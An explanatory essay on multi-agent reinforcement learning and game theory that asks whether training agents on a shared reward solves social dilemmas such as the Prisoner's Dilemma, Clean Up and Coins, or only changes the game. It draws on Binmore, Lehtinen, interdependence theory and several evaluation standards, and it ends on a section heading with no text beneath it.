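# Does Shared Reward Solve Social Dilemmas or Remove Them?

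## What is a social dilemma, and what does training on a shared reward do to it?

A social dilemma is a game in which selfish play by each party leaves all of them worse off than mutual cooperation would. In game theory, a game is any situation in which several parties make choices and what each one gets depends on what the others choose. Fishing fleets that share one stock face a social dilemma, because each gains by catching more, but too much fishing overall depletes the stock. Over the past decade, researchers have simulated such situations in small virtual worlds and trained artificial agents in them. Agents that learn only from their own gains tend to reach the outcome that is bad for everyone, while agents that learn from a shared reward, the sum or average of everyone's gains, often cooperate. Whether they have solved the dilemma is disputed, because agents given a different reward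 are arguably playing a different game.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The best-known social dilemma, the prisoner's dilemma, has two players who each make one move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, who had two colleagues play it 100 times in a row in early 1950. Albert Tucker added the story, in which a prosecutor invites two accomplices, held in separate cells, to confess and so put the blame on each other. Staying silent is the cooperative move because it helps the accomplice, and confessing is defection.

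Each player gets R (reward) if both cooperate and P (punishment) if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T (temptation) and the cooperator gets S (sucker). The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S. The table below uses T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, as do Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

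| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A best reply is the move that gives a player the highest payoff against a given move by the other, so defection is the row player's best reply to both moves. The same is true for the column player. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. To choose defection, each player needs to know only its own payoffs.

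Leibo and colleagues call the two pressures to defect in this game greed and fear. Greed is present when exploiting a cooperator yields more reward than cooperating with it (T > R), and fear is present when defecting against a defector yields more than cooperating with it (P > S). Their definition of a social dilemma is wider than the Prisoner's Dilemma because it requires only one of the two. It also requires mutual cooperation to yield more than mutual defection (R > P), more than cooperating with a defector (R > S), and more than an even chance of being the exploiter or the victim (2R > T + S).

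### From a single move to a course of behaviour

In most real dilemmas, people cooperate through a series of actions. Keeping a river clean, for example, takes many small acts over months, and no single act can be labelled "cooperate". Researchers study this kind of behaviour using Markov games, also known as stochastic games. A Markov game consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and everyone's actions, and a reward function for each player. At every step, all players act at once, the game moves to its next state, and each player receives a reward. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is a Markov game with a single state.

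Agents learn to play such games by reinforcement learning. Each agent has a policy, a rule that chooses an action based on what the agent observes. The agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its policy to increase the total reward it can expect over time, usually giving later rewards somewhat less weight. When several agents learn at once, each agent's environment keeps changing because the others are learning too. Leibo and colleagues simplify the problem by having each agent treat the others as part of the environment.

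Agents normally train in self-play, where they meet only copies of themselves or agents trained alongside them. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two versions of this. In one, all agents run the same learning algorithm but may end up with different policies; in the other, a single policy plays against itself. In both versions, agents succeed with familiar partners, which doesn't establish how they would fare against a selfish stranger.

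A sequential social dilemma is a social dilemma spread over time and space in this way. Leibo and colleagues define it by measurement. They sort policies into a cooperative set and a defecting set, play them against each other in every combination of the two sets, and take the long-run returns as R, S, T and P. If those four numbers satisfy the inequalities above, the Markov game is a sequential social dilemma. Some policies belong to neither set because people and agents can be more or less cooperative, so the researcher has to choose where to draw the lines.

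Two of these games come up often. In Clean Up, agents earn +1 for each apple they collect from an orchard beside a river. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of simulated dilemmas, gives the rules in detail. After the first 50 steps, there is a 50% chance at each step that one more river tile becomes polluted. Apples regrow more slowly as pollution rises, and past a threshold they stop growing. Any agent can remove a little pollution, but cleaning earns nothing directly. It also takes time, and according to *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026), an agent cannot harvest while it cleans. Each agent therefore benefits from a clean river but has an incentive to harvest apples instead of cleaning it.

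Coins has two players, Red and Blue, who move around a grid on which red and blue coins appear. Picking up any coin earns +1, but if the coin is the other player's colour, that player loses 2. Both players do well if they take only their own colour, but their expected reward is 0 if they ignore colour, according to the software library *JaxMARL* (2023). In *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (2017), selfish agents learned to grab every coin on an eight-by-eight grid. Recent work has kept the payoffs but shrunk the board, which is three by three with wrap-around edges in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026).

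Agents have different reasons to defect in the two games. Guo and colleagues found greed in Clean Up, where an agent earned more by leaving to eat once enough others were cleaning. In Coins they found fear. An agent did better by defecting against a defector, but it also did better by cooperating with a cooperator, which is unexpected given the game's rules. Their cooperators were trained on shared reward and their defectors on individual reward, so the result reflects those policies as much as Coins itself.

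### Adding up the rewards

Suppose now that each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma receives the sum of the two payoffs. Mutual cooperation gives each of them 3 + 3 = 6. If one cooperates and the other defects, each gets 0 + 4 = 4, whichever one defected. Mutual defection gives each 1 + 1 = 2.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 6 | 4 |
| **Row defects** | 4 | 2 |

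Against a cooperator, cooperating now brings 6 and defecting brings 4. Against a defector, cooperating brings 4 and defecting brings 2. Cooperation is now the best reply to either move, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. Using the average instead of the sum would halve every number without changing the ranking. The preference reverses because, in the original payoffs, a player who switches from defecting to cooperating loses 1 and gives the other player 3. An individual reward counts only the loss, while a shared reward counts both changes, for a net gain of 2.

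Coins works the same way. Taking the other player's coin earns an agent +1 under individual reward but 1 − 2 = −1 under shared reward, so training on shared reward discourages the agent from taking it.

The reversal does not happen in every Prisoner's Dilemma. In the summed game, a player facing a cooperator gets 2R by cooperating and T + S by defecting. A player facing a defector gets T + S by cooperating and 2P by defecting. Cooperation is therefore the best reply to both moves exactly when two conditions hold:

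2R > T + S and T + S > 2P.

In words, the average of the temptation and sucker payoffs must lie between the punishment and the reward. The first condition, that the average is below the reward, is the familiar one from Leibo and colleagues' definition. If it fails, the team gets its highest total when one player exploits the other. With T = 7 in the running example, that total would be 7, against 6 for mutual cooperation. The second condition, that the average is above the punishment, has had much less attention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some authors include the first condition when they define a Prisoner's Dilemma with numerical payoffs, but apparently nobody includes the second.

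Mutual defection can remain an equilibrium when players share the summed reward. For example, the game with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2.5 and S = 0 is still a Prisoner's Dilemma and still meets the first condition. The summed rewards are 6 for mutual cooperation, 4 when only one player cooperates, and 5 for mutual defection. Against a defector, cooperating brings 4 and defecting brings 5, so mutual defection is an equilibrium alongside mutual cooperation. The players then face what Albrecht and colleagues call equilibrium selection, the problem of settling on the same equilibrium, preferably the better one. The summed game also meets every criterion that Leibo and colleagues set for a social dilemma, even though both players receive the same reward. It qualifies through fear, because a player facing a defector does better by defecting.

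How serious the remaining problem is depends on where learning starts. In this example, cooperating earns more than defecting whenever the other player cooperates more than a third of the time, so agents that begin by acting at random should drift towards cooperation. Agents that have already learned to defect have no reason to switch, since neither gains by cooperating first. Summing the rewards removes the conflict between the players but may leave them with a coordination problem.

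Designers have good practical reasons to train on shared reward. It gives every agent the same objective. It also avoids a difficulty that Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) describe in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*, which is that under individual rewards these games have many poor equilibria in which learners can get stuck. Shared reward can raise returns substantially. When Guo and colleagues switched agents from individual to shared reward, the mean return rose from 39 to 164 in Coins and from 0 to 970 in Clean Up, where the selfish learners had not kept the river clean and so had no apples to eat.

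Shared reward also makes some things harder to learn, because agents can't tell from it which of their actions helped to earn it. This is called the credit-assignment problem. In an example from Albrecht and colleagues, three robots all try to collect something at the same time. Two succeed together, the third fails, and all three receive +1, so training strengthens the failed attempt too. A related problem is the "lazy agent", which contributes little and relies on the others' work. Clean Up seems to suffer from such effects, since Guo and colleagues got their best return there, 1,780, when each agent gave a co-player's reward half the weight of its own. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied pairs of language-model agents in which one plans, the other works out the steps, and both learn from one reward for the final answer. As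 training went on, the second agent often just copied or summarised the first, and the pair's score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.0 to 74.4. They trace part of this to a term in the training formula that favours shorter exchanges, so the shared reward is not the only cause.

Even a team that learns well may divide the reward very unevenly, because the total doesn't depend on who gets it. In the five-player Clean Up experiments of *D3C* (2020), agents trained to maximise the total always ended up with three of them eating apples and two only cleaning. This is a sensible division of labour if one company runs all five agents. But if each agent has a different owner, meaning the person or organisation it works for, two of the owners get no apples for their agents' work.

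Critics therefore object that agents trained on shared reward never faced the dilemma, because they learned to play the summed game, in which they lose nothing by cooperating. Agents serving different owners would still be in the original game, where each owner keeps only its own payoff. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) add that assuming access to other agents' rewards is often unrealistic and builds extra cooperation into the setting.

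## In what sense does adding up the rewards change the game?

The objection that shared reward removes the dilemma instead of solving it runs in four steps:

1. The players' payoffs are part of what defines a game.
2. Adding up the rewards alters the payoffs.
3. Agents that train on the sum therefore play a different game.
4. Their success in that game says nothing about the original one.

The first step is a standard definition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game as two or more players, a set of strategies for each, and a payoff function for each, which records how that player evaluates every possible outcome. An outcome can be a sum of money, but also winning or feeling guilty. The second step is arithmetic. In the running example, adding up the rewards means that mutual cooperation brings each player 6 instead of 3.

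The summed game cannot be a Prisoner's Dilemma, whatever the original payoffs. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator must get more than the cooperator does (T > S), but under a shared reward both get the same. A bad equilibrium may remain, but the players no longer want different things.

So the agents seem to play a different game while they train. It is less clear that they still play it when they act for their owners, or that their success is irrelevant to the original dilemma.

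### Binmore's argument

The economist Ken Binmore has long made a similar complaint against people who try to show that cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma is rational. He distinguishes between modelling a game and analysing it, a distinction that Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, traces to a 1994 book of Binmore's. Modelling a game means writing down the players, their strategies, what they know and their payoffs, and analysing it means working out from these what the players will do. Everything that might move a player, including sympathy and a sense of duty, has to go into the payoffs at the modelling stage. An analyst may not bring in kindness later to get a happier answer, because the payoffs already include it.

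In *Game Theory*, Binmore (2007) fills in the payoff table for two players, Alice and Bob, by first asking what Alice would do if she knew that Bob had cooperated. If she would defect, he writes a larger number for defecting than for cooperating. He then does the same for the case where she knows that Bob has defected. Economists call this approach revealed preference, because the choices come first and the numbers only record them. If Alice would cooperate on learning that Bob had cooperated, cooperation gets the larger number, and the table is not a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two people who care enough about each other were therefore never in the dilemma, rather than having escaped from it.

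Binmore makes the same complaint about a well-known argument for cooperating, that two rational players in the same position must choose alike, so each should choose the option that is better when both choose it. He calls this "a correct analysis of the wrong game", since players whose choices must match aren't choosing independently. In *The Origins of Fair Play* (2007), he says nobody doubts that the players would be better off with new payoffs that made them care more about each other. But he doesn't think this answers the question of what they should do with the payoffs they have.

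One of Binmore's examples from biology comes very close to shared reward. Two birds contest a resource worth 4 units of fitness. Two passive birds split it and get 2 each, an aggressive bird takes all 4 from a passive one, and two aggressive birds fight and get 1 each. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and aggression is the best reply to either behaviour. But a gene also spreads through copies of itself in relatives, so biologists add the relative's fitness to the bird's own, weighted by how closely the two are related. For identical twins the weight is 1, which amounts to adding up the rewards. Two passive twins now score 4 each, as do a passive and an aggressive twin, while two aggressive twins score 2 each. Being passive is now as good as aggression against a passive twin and better against an aggressive one. Binmore calls this game the Prisoner's Delight.

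For ordinary siblings the weight is one half, which gives a different result again. Against a passive sibling, aggression scores 4 and passivity 3. Against an aggressive one, passivity scores 2 and aggression 1.5. Each bird now does best by doing the opposite of the other, so the game has become Chicken. How much a player must care about the other before the dilemma disappears depends on the payoffs. In the running example, a player who gives the other's payoff a weight w gets 3 + 3w by cooperating with a cooperator and 4 by defecting. Against a defector, it gets 4w by cooperating and 1 + w by defecting. Cooperation is better in both cases once w exceeds one third, so the dilemma disappears before the rewards are fully added together at w = 1.

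### Lehtinen's reply

Aki Lehtinen, a philosopher at the University of Helsinki, agrees with much of this, including that payoffs must stay fixed during the analysis and that rational players in a true one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma will defect. In the running example, defecting yields 1 more than cooperating whichever move the other player makes, so it also yields 1 more on average, however likely the other player is to cooperate.

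Lehtinen rejects the idea that players' choices in a game could reveal their payoffs in that game. Observers see only the moves players make, so if both defect, observers don't learn how the players would have ranked the other three outcomes. A deeper difficulty is that players never choose between whole outcomes, since each outcome depends partly on someone else. In an example Lehtinen borrows from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, Darcy can choose whether to propose to Elizabeth but not whether she accepts, so no choice of his could reveal which answer he prefers.

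Binmore asks what Alice would do if she already knew Bob's move, so his method does not rely on choices inside the game. Lehtinen replies that this breaks Binmore's own rule, because a player who knows what the other has done faces a different problem from one who doesn't. Binmore has therefore kept the payoffs fixed but changed the choices on offer. And if we may use imaginary choices like this to settle how people will play, we could just as well ask the players to choose between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and they would choose cooperation.

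This charge is only partly fair. Asking what Alice would do if she knew Bob's move is a reasonable way to build the table, and Lehtinen himself accepts hypothetical choices as an account of what payoffs mean. The problem is that Binmore treats defection as true by definition. To predict defection from the table, he has to assume that a player who would defect if she knew Bob's move, whatever it was, will also defect when she doesn't know it. Hardly anyone would dispute this assumption about a rational player, but it is not part of the table.

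Lehtinen holds that payoffs underlie choices. This matters for shared reward because it means someone can cooperate in a real Prisoner's Dilemma. That player is irrational, but the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. If choices defined payoffs, anyone who cooperated would be playing a different game, and no behaviour could count as cooperating in the dilemma.

It also follows that watching what people do isn't enough to establish which game they are in. Lehtinen discusses an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a guest takes an apple when the bowl holds two but declines when it holds only one. The guest looks inconsistent until one knows that taking the last apple is rude. The same applies to the owners of AI agents. Two firms whose profits form a Prisoner's Dilemma may not be in one if both value a reputation for fair dealing, and only someone who knows this can write down the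 correct payoff table.

### Sympathy and the "true" Prisoner's Dilemma

Many people who first meet the Prisoner's Dilemma feel that mutual cooperation is plainly the right outcome and look for a way to reach it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, thinks this feeling makes the problem harder to understand. In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, he argues that people can't pretend to be wholly selfish just because a textbook tells them to. The thought of an accomplice spending years in prison bothers them, so they change the payoffs without noticing and don't really prefer exploiting a cooperator to cooperating with one.

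Yudkowsky invents a different opponent to remove the sympathy. Four billion people have a fatal disease. Only one substance can cure it, and humanity can produce that substance only by working with a machine from another dimension. The machine cares only about paperclips and wants the substance to make them. It feels no pleasure when it gains paperclips and no pain when it loses them. The two sides meet once, and each can either cooperate or grab extra substance, which destroys some of it.

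| | Machine cooperates | Machine defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Humanity cooperates** | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
| **Humanity defects** | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

This has the structure of the original dilemma, and both sides still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. But few readers will feel that humanity ought to give up a billion lives so the machine can have two paperclips. Yudkowsky thinks rational players can sometimes reach mutual cooperation, when each will cooperate if it expects the other to. But he argues that nobody has grasped the difficulty until they see why defecting against a cooperator is attractive.

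Humanity is trying to save lives here, so it is not selfish in any ordinary sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the dilemma can arise for players with any goals, as long as those goals differ.

The example also shows what an owner can lose by training an agent on summed payoffs. Suppose humanity sends an agent trained on the sum of both players' payoffs, with a billion lives counting as much as one paperclip. Against a cooperating machine, cooperating scores 2 + 2 = 4 and defecting scores 3 + 0 = 3, so the agent would cooperate and give up the extra billion lives. A shared reward looks like simple decency in the usual story about two prisoners because the reader already values something close to the sum of their payoffs, but with the paperclip machine it looks like a serious failure to represent one's own side.

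Laboratory experiments are hard to interpret for a related reason. They nearly always use money as the payoff, and people may care about more than money. According to Binmore's *Game Theory*, inexperienced subjects cooperate a little more than half the time, but after about ten trials only about 10% still do. The subjects may cooperate early on because they care about each other, in which case the money amounts never described their game correctly. In *Why do people cooperate?*, Binmore (2006) grants that people have such feelings but thinks they explain only small sacrifices. He argues that payoffs fitted to beginners' choices fail to predict what the same people do once they have experience.

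He prefers to explain the beginners' behaviour as a habit from another game. In everyday life people deal with each other repeatedly and can punish cheats, so cooperating is in their interest, and they bring the habit into the laboratory. His best evidence comes from the anthropologist Jean Ensminger, who ran an experiment on contributing to a common fund among the Orma, an East African people. Her research assistants recognised it at once as the "harambee" game, after the village collections that pay for things like schools. Villagers enforce contributions to a real harambee, but the Orma contributed generously in the experiment even though nobody made them. If Ensminger's explanation is right, people can carry cooperation from a game in which it benefits them into one in which it doesn't, without any change in their payoffs. Agents trained on shared reward may also carry cooperation into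 games in which it doesn't benefit them.

### Given payoffs and the payoffs people act on

In social psychology, interdependence theory distinguishes the payoffs people are given from the payoffs they act on. John Thibaut and Harold Kelley began the theory in 1959 and set it out more fully in 1978, as the overview *Interdependence theory* recounts. The given payoffs are what each person would get from an outcome if they looked only at their own immediate interests. The effective payoffs guide their choice after they have considered other things, such as the partner's welfare or the future of the relationship. Kelley and Thibaut called the change from given to effective payoffs a transformation. Maximising the joint outcome is one such transformation, and shared reward imposes it on agents.

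Tilley points out in *Prisoners' Dilemmas and Reciprocal Altruists* that altruists can face a Prisoner's Dilemma too. Suppose two friends start with 1 each, and each can accept a favour that gives them 3 and takes 1 from the other. If each cares only about the other, both refuse, to spare the other the loss. They stay at 1 each, although if both had accepted they would have had 3 each, and each would have been happier for the other. Adding up the payoffs avoids this because each friend then counts their own gain as well as the other's loss.

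Jamison (2011), in *Games with Synergistic Preferences*, formalizes the psychologists' idea. He distinguishes a player's base payoff, which leaves out any concern for the others' welfare, from the final utility on which the player acts. In the simplest version, the final utility is a weighted sum of the player's own base payoff and the other players' final utilities. Because the others' utilities may in turn depend on the player's own, Jamison has the players revise their utilities repeatedly until the numbers settle. The numbers don't always settle; if two players each count the other's utility double, each increase in one player's utility raises the other's, and both grow without limit.

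Jamison also notes that an altruist may want to cooperate even with a selfish opponent. Suppose that, in the running example, an altruist adds the opponent's payoff to its own and the opponent defects. The altruist's final utility is the summed reward, which is 4 if it cooperates and 2 if it defects. It therefore cooperates, although its base payoff is 0 and defecting would have brought 1. If the altruist is a person, one can reasonably say that this did no harm, because the person got the outcome they wanted. That is harder to say when the player is an agent working for someone else.

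### The owner's payoff, the training signal and the behaviour

Binmore and Lehtinen discuss players who choose for themselves. An AI agent's situation has three separate parts. The owner's payoff is what the person or organisation behind the agent gains or loses. The training signal is the number that the learning algorithm is designed to increase. The learned behaviour is the policy that training produces. Under individual reward, the owner's payoff and the training signal are the same number, so the difference is easy to overlook. Shared reward changes the training signal but not the owner's payoff.

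| Owner's agent | Co-player | Owner's payoff | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 6 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 4 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 4 | 4 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 2 |

The claim that team-trained agents "play another game" is therefore ambiguous, because "player" can mean the agent or the owner. During training the player is the agent, and the critics are right. A Markov game includes a reward function for each player, so changing the reward functions makes a new Markov game. The economists' definition of utility leads to the same conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, many theorists use "utility" to mean whatever an agent's behaviour consistently tends to bring about, and they apply it to bees and firms as readily as to people. By that definition, if an agent reliably maximises the sum of the rewards,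 that sum is its utility.

Once training ends and the owner deploys the agent, the training signal has no further effect unless the agent keeps learning. The agent then interacts with another owner's agent, and the outcome brings each owner a gain or a loss. If those gains and losses form a Prisoner's Dilemma, the owners are in one, whether an agent's policy came from training on the full sum of rewards, from training that gave the co-player's payoff half weight, or from a programmer who wrote it by hand. "Always cooperate" is a permissible strategy in that game, and two agents that follow it earn their owners 3 each instead of 1.

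This greatly weakens the purely verbal objection that agents with summed rewards can't have cooperated in a social dilemma because they were never in one. The agents learned in one game and act in another, much as the Orma seem to have done. It also doesn't follow that success in the summed game is uninformative about the original. In a game such as Clean Up, cooperating takes a long course of coordinated behaviour, so learning that agents can acquire such behaviour at all is informative, and one can measure what it would earn each owner.

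The practical objection becomes stronger because the shared reward is 4 whenever exactly one agent defects, so the training signal is the same whether an agent exploits the other side or is exploited by it. For the agent's owner, these are the best and the worst outcomes in the game. Against a defector, cooperating earns a shared reward of 4 instead of 2 but leaves the owner 1 worse off. Even against a cooperator, an owner could get 4 instead of 3 by sending an agent that defects. Owners are therefore still tempted to defect when they choose which agent to send, even though training has removed that temptation from the agents.

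An owner also can't take comfort in the agent's preferences, as one might with Jamison's altruist. The exploited agent would have scored 4 in training, but its owner gets 0. But if one company owns both agents and keeps everything they earn, its payoff is the sum of theirs, and by Binmore's reasoning there was no dilemma between owners to begin with. When the owners are separate, a fair test of team-trained agents has to count each owner's payoff and include the selfish co-players that another owner would have reason to send.

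## What would count as solving a social dilemma?

People can agree about what a group of team-trained agents did and still disagree about whether the agents solved the dilemma, partly because they use the word "solve" differently. In game theory, solving a game usually means working out what rational players will do, so the solution of the running example is mutual defection. Researchers who train agents normally mean getting out of that bad outcome. In their survey, Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge (2024), in *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas*, look at mechanisms for "promoting and maintaining mutual cooperation", which is broad enough to include at least four standards:

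1. The team-total standard: these particular agents reach a high combined payoff when they play together.
2. The equilibrium standard: cooperation is an equilibrium under the original payoffs, so no player gains by abandoning it alone.
3. The good-partner standard: a single agent, whoever it meets, cooperates with cooperators, resists defectors, forgives, and makes cooperation its partner's best choice.
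4. The stranger standard: the agents' behaviour still works with co-players they never met in training.

### High totals and stable cooperation

The team total is easy to measure and widely used. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) measures cooperation as the sum of all agents' rewards over an episode. Shared reward trains agents to maximise this sum, so it meets the team-total standard if the learning works. But a high total can still leave one owner with nothing. The total also excludes everyone but the players, so firms that fix prices reach a high total at their customers' expense.

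Adding up payoffs is also only one way to measure how well a group does. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, consider judging a group by its worst-off member, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. In the running example, a player who cooperates against a defector, instead of defecting too, raises the total from 2 to 4 but lowers the worst-off player's payoff from 1 to 0. They call a game a social dilemma only if cooperating always benefits the group, so the Prisoner's Dilemma isn't one by the Rawlsian measure.

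An experiment in *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) shows how much the team-total and equilibrium standards can differ. Two simple learners, each starting with a 25% chance of cooperating, played 4,000 episodes of a one-move game. A third agent, the planner, watched their moves and learned to give extra rewards and punishments that would raise the learners' total payoff. The researchers then switched the planner off and let the learners continue for another 4,000 episodes.

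They tried three games: the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs of the running example, a version of Chicken, and Stag Hunt. In Stag Hunt, nobody can do better than mutual cooperation, but a player who expects the other to defect should defect too. The table gives the probability of mutual cooperation at the end of each run.

| | No planner | Planner on | Planner switched off again |
|---|---|---|---|
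| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| **Chicken** | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| **Stag Hunt** | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

While the planner was on, the learners met the team-total standard in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, their combined payoff reached 5.975 out of a possible 6. But the planner did this by changing the payoffs until neither greed nor fear remained, and Baumann and colleagues say that the modified game was no longer a social dilemma. They add that a planner that could give unlimited rewards could always make a game fully cooperative by adding the others' rewards to each player's own, which amounts to a shared reward.

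Cooperation lasted only in Stag Hunt, where it was already an equilibrium and the learners just needed help to reach it. Shared reward can solve a Stag Hunt by the equilibrium standard, because the agents have no reason to stop cooperating when their original payoffs return. The payoffs alone determine whether cooperation is an equilibrium, so no training method can meet that standard in a one-move Prisoner's Dilemma, and this shouldn't count against shared reward in particular.

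The relapse also depended on the agents continuing to learn from their original payoffs. An agent that had stopped learning would have kept cooperating, and only its owner would have been tempted to defect.

Willis and colleagues think that even an equilibrium is too weak a requirement. They call a dilemma resolved only if the outcome with the highest total payoff is dominant, meaning that each player's part in it is the best reply to anything the others do. They illustrate the difference with a three-player game called Too Many Cooks in Prison, in which people decide whether to pay their taxes. The government spends the money on useful public projects but wastes some of it if everyone pays. The total payoff is 7 when one person evades tax, 6 when all three pay and 0 when nobody pays.

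Suppose the three agree that each will keep three fifths of their payoff and split the rest equally between the other two. Each outcome with a single evader is then an equilibrium, so the game passes the weaker test. But the evader ends up with 3 and the two payers with 2 each, and the arrangement doesn't determine who evades. If two people try, the total falls to 5. Willis and colleagues conclude that anyone who claims to have resolved a dilemma should specify which solution concept they mean. The players might reach an outcome with one evader if they could follow a trusted signal that assigned each of them an action, but without one they would need different transfers that single out one evader in advance.

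### Being a good partner

The good-partner standard comes from the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who studied which strategies do well in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich, at Facebook's AI laboratory, adapted it for learning agents. *Towards AI that can solve social dilemmas* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2018) explains why such agents are hard to build and proposes a way to measure a strategy's success.

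Lerer and Peysakhovich use three measures. Write V₁(X, Y) for the first player's expected payoff when it uses strategy X and the second player uses Y, and V₂(X, Y) for the second player's. C stands for a purely cooperative strategy and D for a purely selfish one. Then:

SelfMatch(X) = V₁(X, X)

Safety(X) = V₁(X, D) − V₁(D, D)

IncentC(X) = V₂(X, C) − V₂(X, D)

SelfMatch is what an agent earns against a copy of itself. Safety is what the agent earns against a defector minus what it would have earned by defecting too, so a negative value means the defector can exploit it. IncentC is how much the agent's partner gains by cooperating instead of defecting. If IncentC is negative, a selfish partner will defect.

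In the running example, the two simplest strategies score as follows.

| | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 3 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| **Always defect** | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

Always cooperating works well between copies but leaves an agent open to exploitation. Always defecting avoids that risk but earns little. Neither strategy gives a partner any reason to cooperate, because the partner gains 1 by defecting against either one.

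Mixing the two strategies doesn't help. An agent that cooperates with probability p, whatever its partner does, has a SelfMatch of 1 + 2p, a Safety of −p and an IncentC of −1. Cooperating more often therefore makes it less safe and leaves its IncentC unchanged. To raise IncentC above zero, an agent has to treat cooperators and defectors differently, which it normally can't do until it has seen how its partner behaves. The good-partner standard therefore suits games that last more than one move. The best-known strategy that meets it is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies its partner's last move.

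The three measures leave out part of what Axelrod wanted. They don't test forgiveness, because both partners behave the same way throughout. A strategy that cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever could score as well as tit-for-tat, even though a single mistake would end cooperation for good. A good Safety score also doesn't rule out exploitation by an opponent that defects only occasionally.

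In the running example, training on shared reward produces an agent that always cooperates. It gets the highest possible SelfMatch but scores −1 on both Safety and IncentC. Even if the agent met a defector during training, it would learn not to resist, because cooperating would still bring the higher shared reward. In a longer game, resisting might raise the shared reward if it brought the defector back to cooperation, but partners trained on the same shared reward rarely give an agent the chance to learn this.

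### Behaving well among strangers

Even an agent that can handle both pure cooperators and pure defectors may do badly with a co-player whose habits it has never seen. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2021) gives the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority among human drivers and competitors' cars or will soon outnumber them, so it needs cars that can cope with either situation.

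Melting Pot, a collection of more than 80 tests, lets agents practise a game without limit, then has them play it with unfamiliar co-players without learning any further. The main score is the average return of the agents under test, excluding their co-players' returns. The agents under test are a small minority of the players in some tests and a large majority in others.

Melting Pot also includes a "universalization" test, which fills every place in the game with copies of one agent to see what would happen if everyone behaved that way. An agent that always cooperates passes easily in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Earlier experiments in Clean Up produced a division of labour in which three agents ate and two only cleaned. This arrangement would probably fail the test, because a group of only eaters would soon have a dirty river and no apples.

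Shared reward does not address the stranger standard, because it determines what an agent learns to maximise, not which partners it trains with. A designer could combine shared reward with a wide variety of training partners, or individual reward with pure self-play. In Melting Pot, agents that scored well with familiar partners often did not score well with strangers. Even a few strangers can do a lot of damage. In Harvest, a simulated orchard where apples stop growing back if agents pick too many, Guo and colleagues found that a single defector severely reduced everyone else's returns.

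### Changing motives, strategies or rules

The sociologist Peter Kollock sorted proposed solutions to social dilemmas into three kinds. Motivational solutions rely on people who care to some extent about what happens to others. Strategic solutions assume that people are selfish but let them influence each other through their behaviour, for example by returning favours and refusing them to cheats. Structural solutions change the rules of the game, so that cooperating is better rewarded or defecting becomes harder.

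Conditional cooperation is a strategic solution. A contract that obliges owners to pool their gains, or fines them for defecting, is a structural one. Shared reward is harder to classify because it works differently for agents and owners. For the agents in training, it is structural because it replaces the payoffs of their game. For the owners, the rules stay the same, and it is closest to a motivational solution because each owner sends an agent trained to give weight to the other side's payoff.

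Willis and colleagues point out that designers who add a reward for helping others often don't explain where it comes from, and that an independent, self-interested party may have no good reason to adopt it. They propose instead that players transfer part of their real payoffs to one another, which changes what the recipients gain.

Kollock's way of sorting solutions is closer to interdependence theory than to Binmore, because it keeps people's motives separate from the payoffs they are given. The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the same separation in an earlier review, *Social Dilemmas* (1980), where he says that altruism, social norms and conscience are the motives that do most to make people cooperate. Few people, he says, would choose $500 for themselves and nothing for a friend over $498 each. Separating motives from payoffs helps an AI agent's owner keep the external payoffs in view.

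### Who may change the game?

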